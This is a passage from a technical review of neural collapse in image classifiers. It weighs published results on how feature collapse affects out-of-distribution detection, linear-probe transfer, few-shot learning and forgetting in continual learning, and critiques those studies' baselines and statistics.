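### Problems with comparing layers

The projector and encoder differ in more than collapse, and any of these differences could affect detection. The projector is deeper, has normalised outputs and feeds the classifier that the network was trained with. The energy score is computed from logits, which the encoder doesn't produce, so the encoder's score presumably comes from a separate classifier. With VGG17, that classifier had an error of 15.5% on the training classes, compared with 12.6% for the projector's classifier.

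Comparing whole networks removes some of them. Here the ordinary network has the standard architecture, and the modified one uses its projector for detection and its encoder for transfer.

| Network | NC1, ordinary | NC1, projector | Detection error, ordinary | Detection error, modified | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.766 | 0.393 | 94.92% | 65.10% | 49.54% | 41.85% |
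| ResNet-18 | 1.110 | 0.341 | 97.40% | 69.70% | 49.42% | 47.72% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.467 | 2.748 | 90.17% | 83.16% | 52.68% | 52.63% |

For ViT-Tiny, the modified network detects better by seven points although its projector is less collapsed than the ordinary network, so stronger NC1 collapse cannot explain the gain. Among the encoders, VGG17's is also much less collapsed than the ordinary VGG17 (NC1 of 2.175 against 0.766), yet it has a lower detection error (87.62% against 94.92%).

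The ordinary networks are also a weak baseline. At this threshold, the energy score performed near chance (95% error) on the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18, with errors of 93% and 97% on NINCO, a set of images with no ImageNet classes. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 49.8% on NINCO for the energy score on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. The networks and training sets differ, but even the VGG17 projector has a much higher error, at 67.7%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a problem specific to this training recipe.

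Some of the OOD data is also arguably in-distribution. ImageNet-100 contains 19 dog breeds, including the boxer and the Chihuahua, and one of the eight OOD datasets consists of photographs of cats and dogs, so a detector that accepts many of these dogs is not clearly wrong.

Harun and colleagues also trained many variants of VGG17, which allows a better test because the same layer can be compared across networks. The table orders the variants by the projector's NC1, from most to least collapsed.

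| Projector variant | NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier also frozen as a simplex frame | 0.088 | 69.49% |
| No entropy term in the encoder | 0.260 | 67.46% |
| Twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.73% |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.47% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| Main design | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| Entropy weight doubled | 0.428 | 65.87% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84% |
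| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| No scaling to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.93% |

Across these ten variants, the correlation between NC1 and detection error is only 0.07, or about 0.2 without the one-layer projector. Freezing the projector and scaling its output each lowered NC1 and improved detection, as the theory predicts. But the most collapsed variant detects worse than the main design, and two variants with almost the same NC1, 0.372 and 0.375, differ by 18 points in detection error. The projector's design seems to matter, but NC1 seems to be a poor guide to which design works.

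### Forcing clusters together

Ray (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction in *Don't Collapse Your Features*. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 for up to 40 epochs with and without CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls each feature towards a centre for its class and so directly promotes NC1. Ray combined features from a middle and a late stage of the network.

The detector computes the Mahalanobis distance of the combined feature after scaling the feature to length 1, the feature's cosine similarity to the nearest class mean, and the entropy of the softmax. A small network turns these three numbers into one score. Ray trained this network on CIFAR10 validation images, Gaussian noise and 5,000 images of house numbers, so two of the three OOD test sets contain a kind of image used in its training.

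| OOD data | AUROC with CenterLoss | AUROC without | With CenterLoss, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.6% | 93.7% | 92.3% ± 1.3 |
| CIFAR100, 50 classes | 89.6% | 90.8% | 89.3% ± 0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% ± 2.1 |
| Average | 93.7% | 94.8% | 93.4% ± 0.9 |

The first two columns come from a single random seed. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, and its average ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% over five seeds. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is as large as the observed gap. The CIFAR100 result is more convincing because the variation is smaller and the network without CenterLoss scored well above the five-seed average with CenterLoss. CIFAR100 is also the only OOD set from which the small network had seen no examples.

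Ray suggests that tight clusters either reduce the space between classes or make the covariance matrix unreliable. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with CenterLoss tripling the ratio used to describe class compactness, from 2.5 to 7.5, because a higher ratio means the classes have more room relative to their spread. The second is plausible because Mahalanobis distance divides by variances, which CenterLoss shrinks. The experiment cannot isolate this effect, because the final score also depends on the softmax and on the trained small network.

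Ray misreads another ablation, which calls for some caution. Ray describes removing house numbers from the calibration data as harmful, but the average AUROC in the table rises slightly, from 93.66% to 93.77%, and the AUROC on house numbers rises too.

### Simple images that nearest neighbours miss

Peng and colleagues attribute a failure of ordinary nearest-neighbour distance to the concentration of variance. In a Wide ResNet, they found that the principal subspace held 28 times as much variance as the remaining directions for CIFAR10 (96.6% of the total) and 490 times as much for CIFAR100 (99.8%). They argue that an unfamiliar image can match a familiar one in the principal subspace and differ only in the remaining directions, where the difference is too small to affect the distance.

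Suppose a new familiar image and an unfamiliar one both lie 0.20 from their neighbours in the principal subspace, but in the residual the familiar image is 0.02 away and the unfamiliar one is 0.10 away. Their total distances are 0.201 and 0.224, a difference of about 11%, which ordinary variation between images could hide. In the residual alone, the unfamiliar image is five times as far from its neighbours as the familiar one.

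The residual is hidden in this example because familiar images have a spread of 0.20 within the principal subspace. If collapse were complete on new images as well as training images, that spread would be zero and even a tiny residual would stand out. The problem is therefore incomplete collapse on new images, combined with a distance that adds the principal and residual parts together. Large principal variance does not by itself hide the residual, because most of that variance comes from differences between classes, and nearest neighbours usually belong to the same class.

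Their method, D-KNN, computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each subspace separately. It standardises each distance using the mean and standard deviation of the distances among training images, then averages the two results. The table gives the FPR@95, averaged over seven OOD datasets, for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR100.

| OOD data | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
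| MNIST | 0.01% | 100.0% | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 44.3% | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| Textures | 85.3% | 42.3% | 41.0% | 35.6% |
| Average | 50.6% | 72.1% | 36.8% | 26.7% |

Separating the subspaces nearly eliminates KNN's errors on handwritten digits. But the energy score made almost no errors on them even without the separation, so the network's logits already contained the information needed to detect them. The benefit also varies with the architecture. On a DenseNet-101, D-KNN had a lower average error than KNN (17.6% against 23.4%) but a higher error on MNIST (5.5% against 1.6%). On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it lowered the average error from 57.1% to 54.6% but raised the error on ImageNet-O from 64.9% to 74.5%.

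Peng and colleagues also prove that the detection risk vanishes as the spread σ of the familiar scores goes to zero, provided that the average unfamiliar score stays at least Δ higher. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction 4σ²/Δ² of familiar images then lies more than halfway across the gap. The theorem assumes the gap instead of deriving it, and the proof does not bound the share of unfamiliar images that fall on the wrong side. If the assumption holds, though, the theorem implies that stronger collapse makes detection easier. One of their experiments is consistent with this. It used supervised contrastive training, which explicitly pulls images of a class together and, according to them, often collapses features more severely than cross-entropy. On CIFAR10 it lowered KNN's average FPR@95 from 30.3% to 10.9%.

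### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of score. On the Wide ResNet above, switching from energy to KNN lowers the FPR@95 on house numbers by 45 points and raises it on MNIST by 31, without changing the features. Both changes are larger than the 22-point difference between the VGG17 encoder and its projector. Harun and colleagues used only energy, while Ray used a mixture built around Mahalanobis distance, so both results could be correct for the scores they tested. On classifiers trained on a single kind of image, energy also often failed where Mahalanobis distance still worked.

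Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested the link between geometry and scores more broadly. They trained VGG-13 networks and vision transformers on four image datasets with three training methods. For each network, they ranked many detection scores and measured eight aspects of NC1 to NC3. They used the Mantel test to check whether pairs of networks with similar collapse measures also had similar rankings of scores. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, and an association remained after they controlled for accuracy on the training classes.

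These correlations show that the best score depends on the network's geometry, not that collapse improves detection. Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks whose weights aligned with the class means, while scores based on gradients or the shape of the feature cloud did better in less collapsed ones. The evaluation also counts misclassified familiar images as failures, so it measures something slightly different from OOD detection alone.

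The link was strong enough to help choose scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the VGG-13 networks to train a predictor that takes only the eight collapse measures and returns a shortlist of scores. On ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available one than any single fixed score did. That comparison favours the shortlist, because its best score is picked after the results are known, while the alternative is a single score fixed in advance.

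Results also depend on how different the OOD data is from the training data. In the same benchmark, scores based on the margin between logits did best on convolutional networks when the OOD data was near, and scores that use feature geometry became more competitive for farther data. Among training methods, LogitNorm helped more with far OOD data than with near OOD data in tests by Ding and colleagues, and feature normalisation on Tiny ImageNet helped with house numbers but not with CIFAR100.

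The effect of collapse on detection seems less simple than the opposing claims suggest. In Haas and colleagues' direct training experiment, detection improved for a few epochs and then declined. In Harun and colleagues' study, the most collapsed projector did not give the best detection. Both results would fit an optimum at moderate collapse. But the two studies used different scores and datasets, and neither varied the degree of collapse while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show where such an optimum would lie.

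The way a network reaches collapse is the hardest cause to separate from the others, because each method changes something besides NC1 that a score might use. CenterLoss shrinks clusters without arranging the class means in a simplex frame. Feature normalisation also lets feature lengths carry information, a frozen projector adds layers, and a high softmax temperature can remove directions that separate classes. A cleaner test would vary only the strength of collapse, keep accuracy constant and compare several scores on near and far data. One way to do this would be to use the term that Han and colleagues subtracted from the loss, which prevented collapse in a ResNet-18 without lowering its accuracy.

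## What is lost when the features are reused for new classes

People reuse trained features to classify images from classes the network never saw in training, usually with a linear probe, and complete collapse would be bad for this. If every image of a class has the same feature vector, the vector encodes only the class label, so no probe can distinguish two kinds of image within that class.

Information about new classes is also lost if their images land on the old class means. Suppose a network maps 80% of wolf photographs to its dog mean and 20% to its cat mean, and maps 60% of fox photographs to the dog mean and 40% to the cat mean. The best a probe can do is answer "wolf" at the dog mean and "fox" at the cat mean. With equal numbers of wolves and foxes, it is right for 80% of the wolves and 40% of the foxes, or 60% overall, and more training images for the probe would not raise this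 limit.

Real features keep some spread, especially on new images. What matters then is whether a probe can use it.

### A faint direction and a penalised probe

In a simple example, two new classes are labelled +1 and −1, and each image's feature vector has two coordinates. The first lies in the class subspace, equals +1 or −1, and matches the new label for 80% of images. The second lies in the residual subspace and equals ε times the label for every image, so it separates the new classes perfectly, however small ε > 0 is.

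A ridge-regression probe chooses weights w_1 and w_2 that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty λ(w_1² + w_2²). The correlation between the first coordinate and the label is ρ = 0.6. Solving for the weights shows that the probe gets every image right only if

λ < ε²(1 − ρ²) / (ρ − ε²).

For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.011. Above it, the probe follows the first coordinate and its accuracy drops to 80%. For ε = 0.01, the limit is only about 0.0001, because the probe needs a weight of 1/ε to rely on the faint coordinate alone, and the penalty grows with the square of that weight.

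Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the probe would set ε to 1 and remove the limit. This helps less in a real network, because faint directions rarely line up with single coordinates.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) identified where in the network this loss occurs. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on small images and fitted a linear probe to every layer. The early layers, which they call the extractor, build linearly separable features. The later layers, the tunnel, start where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR10 the tunnel started at layer 7 of 19, and in a ResNet-34 at layer 20 of 34.

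Inside the tunnel, probe accuracy on CIFAR10 hardly changed, but the numerical rank of the features fell to roughly the number of classes. In most of the networks, probes for ten CIFAR100 classes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, then lost accuracy as the rank fell.

The rank is the number of singular values of the covariance above a thousandth of the largest, so a direction is not counted once its standard deviation is below about 3% of the strongest one's. When the rank is low, the information may therefore still be present but too faint for a penalised probe to use. Rank also does not fully explain the loss of probe accuracy, because in the temperature experiments described earlier, accuracy fell in some networks while the rank of the logits did not.

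Adding layers made the tunnel longer. In fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of how many layers followed. The tunnel's weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their initial values made the network perform much worse, so these layers do contribute something.

### What sets the strength of the tunnel

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, objected to defining the tunnel by accuracy on the training classes. In one of their VGGs, that accuracy reached the 95% mark at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets began to fall at layer 9. They instead measured the accuracy retained, which is the probe accuracy at the penultimate layer as a percentage of the best layer's.

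They trained 64 networks, mostly on ImageNet-100, and tested each on eight other datasets. Thirty-nine of the networks retained less than 80% on average, and four retained at least 95%. The table gives some of their paired comparisons.

| Comparison | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Without → with random cropping and flipping | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| VGG with 17 layers → 11 layers | 69.4% → 89.2% |
| VGG with → without pooling in its first two stages | 64.9% → 84.4% |
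| ResNet-34 → 11-layer VGG | 62.8% → 87.2% |

Harun and colleagues use the last row to test the effect of the number of parameters per training image, but the two networks also differ in depth and design.

In a regression over eight variables, the number of classes had the largest effect on retained accuracy. Dividing a fixed training set of 10,000 images among 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had a much smaller effect.

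The evidence on image resolution is weaker. Increasing it from 32 to 224 pixels a side had a small effect on accuracy retained and a large effect on a second measure, the product of above-chance accuracy on the training classes and above-chance accuracy on the other datasets. That product also rises when a network is more accurate in general.

Among eight networks pretrained on all of ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. Harun and colleagues' revised hypothesis is therefore that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, and can take up the whole network. Harun's later design, which places an uncollapsed encoder below a collapsed projector, is a way to keep features transferable when the data are less diverse.

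### Tests on larger pretrained models

Studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether the last layer of a large model is the best one to reuse. According to Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Skean and colleagues found better features in the middle layers of language models but not in those of DINOv2 or ordinary vision transformers, while Bolya and colleagues found better features in the middle layers of vision models trained with contrastive losses.

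Odonnat and colleagues probed 15 vision models on 18 datasets, at every layer and at eight points within each layer. Among the models with 307 million parameters, the best point beat the last layer's output by an average of 4.4 percentage points in a supervised vision transformer, 2.4 in DINOv2 and 1.7 in the newer DINOv3. Gains were smaller for models pretrained on more data, and larger on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87).

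That correlation is partly expected, because a dataset with a high error has more room for improvement. In the supervised transformer, using the best point removed about half of the error on flower photographs but only 7% of it on Quickdraw's doodles, which are much harder to classify. The gains are also upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best point by its test accuracy.

The best point was most often an activation inside the last layer's block, not the block's output or an earlier layer. These activations generally have more dimensions than the output, which by itself gives a linear probe more features to use.

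A controlled test fits the tunnel account better. When the new data differed a lot from the pretraining data, probes on the middle layers were the most accurate. Once the model was fine-tuned on the new data, probe accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer, because the late layers had adapted to the task the network learned last.

### Losses that separate classes more

The studies so far compare layers or training sets. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues kept both fixed and changed the loss in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then fitted linear probes on the features for eight other datasets. They used held-out images to choose the strength of each probe's regularization penalty, so a badly set penalty is unlikely to explain the results.

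Class separation here is one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average over all pairs of images. It is 1 when the features of each class collapse to a single point. The table shows five of the losses and three of the transfer datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
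| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on logit size | 77.7% | 0.60 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Label smoothing trains the classifier to be slightly less than fully confident, and cosine softmax uses only the angles between features and weights. All eight alternatives to plain cross-entropy separated the classes more than it did. Losses that separated the classes more tended to have lower average transfer accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

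The losses differ in other ways too, so comparing a single loss at different temperatures gives more convincing evidence. Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77, and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Hui and colleagues also report that stronger collapse on the training set was associated with worse transfer results in some settings.

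More separated features had an advantage on ImageNet itself. When Kornblith and colleagues replaced the final layer with one trained on 40,000 validation images, the features from plain cross-entropy did worst. They describe the more separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

The damage is mostly limited to frozen features. Networks trained with the nine losses had similar layers except in the last third of the network. After full fine-tuning on the new datasets, all nine averaged between 85.1% and 86.4% accuracy.

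### Collapse that carries over to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measure collapse for a pair of classes, much as Han and colleagues did, by

V = (Var_1 + Var_2) / (2‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²),

where Var is the within-class variance.

The bound assumes that the source classes and the new classes are drawn at random from the same larger pool. A network that makes V small for many source classes should then make it small for new classes too, just as a classifier that fits many images should do well on new images. The gap between V on the source classes and V on new ones shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of source classes, so four times as many classes halve it. The bound also requires the network to keep the means of all the classes in the pool apart, and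 nothing guarantees that it will.

A small V for the new classes makes them easy to learn from few examples. With k classes and n examples of each, assigning each image to the nearest estimated class mean has an expected error of at most about 16(k−1)V(1 + 1/n). For five classes and five examples of each, this is about 77V. Guessing has an error of 80%, so the bound is informative only if V is below about 0.01. The bounds for Gaussian features are much tighter.

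Galanti and colleagues ran the few-shot tests described earlier with 5 to 60 source classes. With more source classes, V fell on the new classes and few-shot accuracy rose. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) reports the same pattern.

But V on the source classes tended to be larger in networks trained on more classes, because their task was harder. Few-shot accuracy therefore improved as the new classes collapsed more and the source classes collapsed less. Training for longer did not always help. Using the network that did best on source test images in the first 60 epochs, instead of averaging over epochs 90 to 100, raised five-shot accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 72.4% to 74.7%.

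### How both findings can hold

Galanti and colleagues varied the classes, while Kornblith and colleagues varied how tightly the features cluster within a fixed set of classes. Both results can be explained by whether a new distinction falls between the source classes or within them.

Collapse preserves differences between source classes and removes differences within them. Telling car models apart depends on details such as the shape of a headlight, which vary within ImageNet's few car classes. The losses that tighten the source classes hurt transfer most on cars. They did little harm on pets, and some helped slightly, because 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are ImageNet classes.

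With more source classes, the network has to keep some differences that would otherwise fall within a single class. New classes from the same pool are also more likely to differ in ways that some source classes do. But ImageNet's thousand classes were not enough to distinguish car models, so having many classes does not solve the problem when a new task depends on finer details.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, make the requirement more precise. For two new classes whose means are a distance D apart, let ṼD² be the variance along the line joining the means. If the means are known, the argument with Cantelli's inequality that Sakamoto and Sato used limits the error to

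Ṽ / (Ṽ + 1/4) ≤ 4Ṽ.

With Ṽ = 0.01, the error is at most 3.8%. If the features vary just as much in 500 other directions, V is about 5 and the earlier bound is useless, but the classes are still easy to separate. Luthra and colleagues found that self-supervised training reduces the variance along these lines while leaving the total variance large.

They also prove that if Ṽ is small for two independent ways of dividing the images into equal halves, the two separating directions must be nearly perpendicular. Each further distinction therefore needs its own direction, and features confined to C−1 dimensions have room for only C−1 of them. For good transfer, the features must vary little within each new class along the directions that separate the new classes, but still vary in other directions that other tasks can use.

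### Features of tasks no longer in training

Continual learning trains one network on a series of tasks, and the network often forgets the earlier ones. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR10 classes and then on the other five, and saved the extractor and tunnel after each task. Harun and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 classes from ImageNet-100. The table gives accuracy on the first task for 32×32-pixel images.

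| Extractor | Tunnel | VGG-19, 5 classes per task | ResNet-18, 50 classes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| from task 1 | from task 1 | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| from task 1 | from task 2 | 92.5% | 37.6% |
| from task 2, retrained on task 1 | from task 1 | 56.1% | 51.4% |
| from task 2, retrained on task 1 | none | 74.4% | 45.6% |

With five classes per task, the tunnels were interchangeable, and removing the tunnel made the first task easier to recover. With 50 classes, the tunnel had learned something specific to its task, and keeping it helped. The network and the dataset changed along with the number of classes, so the comparison does not show which of the three matters.

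*Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, a loss of accuracy at the network's output, from deep forgetting, a loss of accuracy for a linear probe refitted on the old classes. The paper reports that when training moved to a new task without any old data, the old class means quickly lost almost all of their component in the class subspace and then looked like the means of classes the network had not yet seen.

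The remaining separation between the old classes lies mainly in the residual subspace, where the loss gradient no longer acts but weight decay does. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive that, with learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the old class means by 1 − ηλ. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR100 with η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and about 15,600 steps per task. If the formula held throughout, the old means would keep 86% of their length after one further task and 25% after nine. The derivation assumes that the average feature of an old class is perpendicular to the class subspace. This is the same condition as NC5, and it puts little constraint on individual images.

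Replay, which mixes a few stored examples of old classes into later training, keeps the old classes partly represented in the class subspace. Storing a small number of examples did much more to prevent deep forgetting than shallow forgetting. The features of the few stored images collapse onto their class means, so many decision boundaries fit them equally well, and most of those boundaries misclassify other images of the same classes.

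Small stores of old data do not always protect the features, though. In a version of the CIFAR100 experiment with only ten feature dimensions and 5% of the old data stored, deep forgetting was 26 points and shallow forgetting was 52 points when each task added new classes. But networks pretrained on ImageNet showed almost no deep forgetting even with very little replay.
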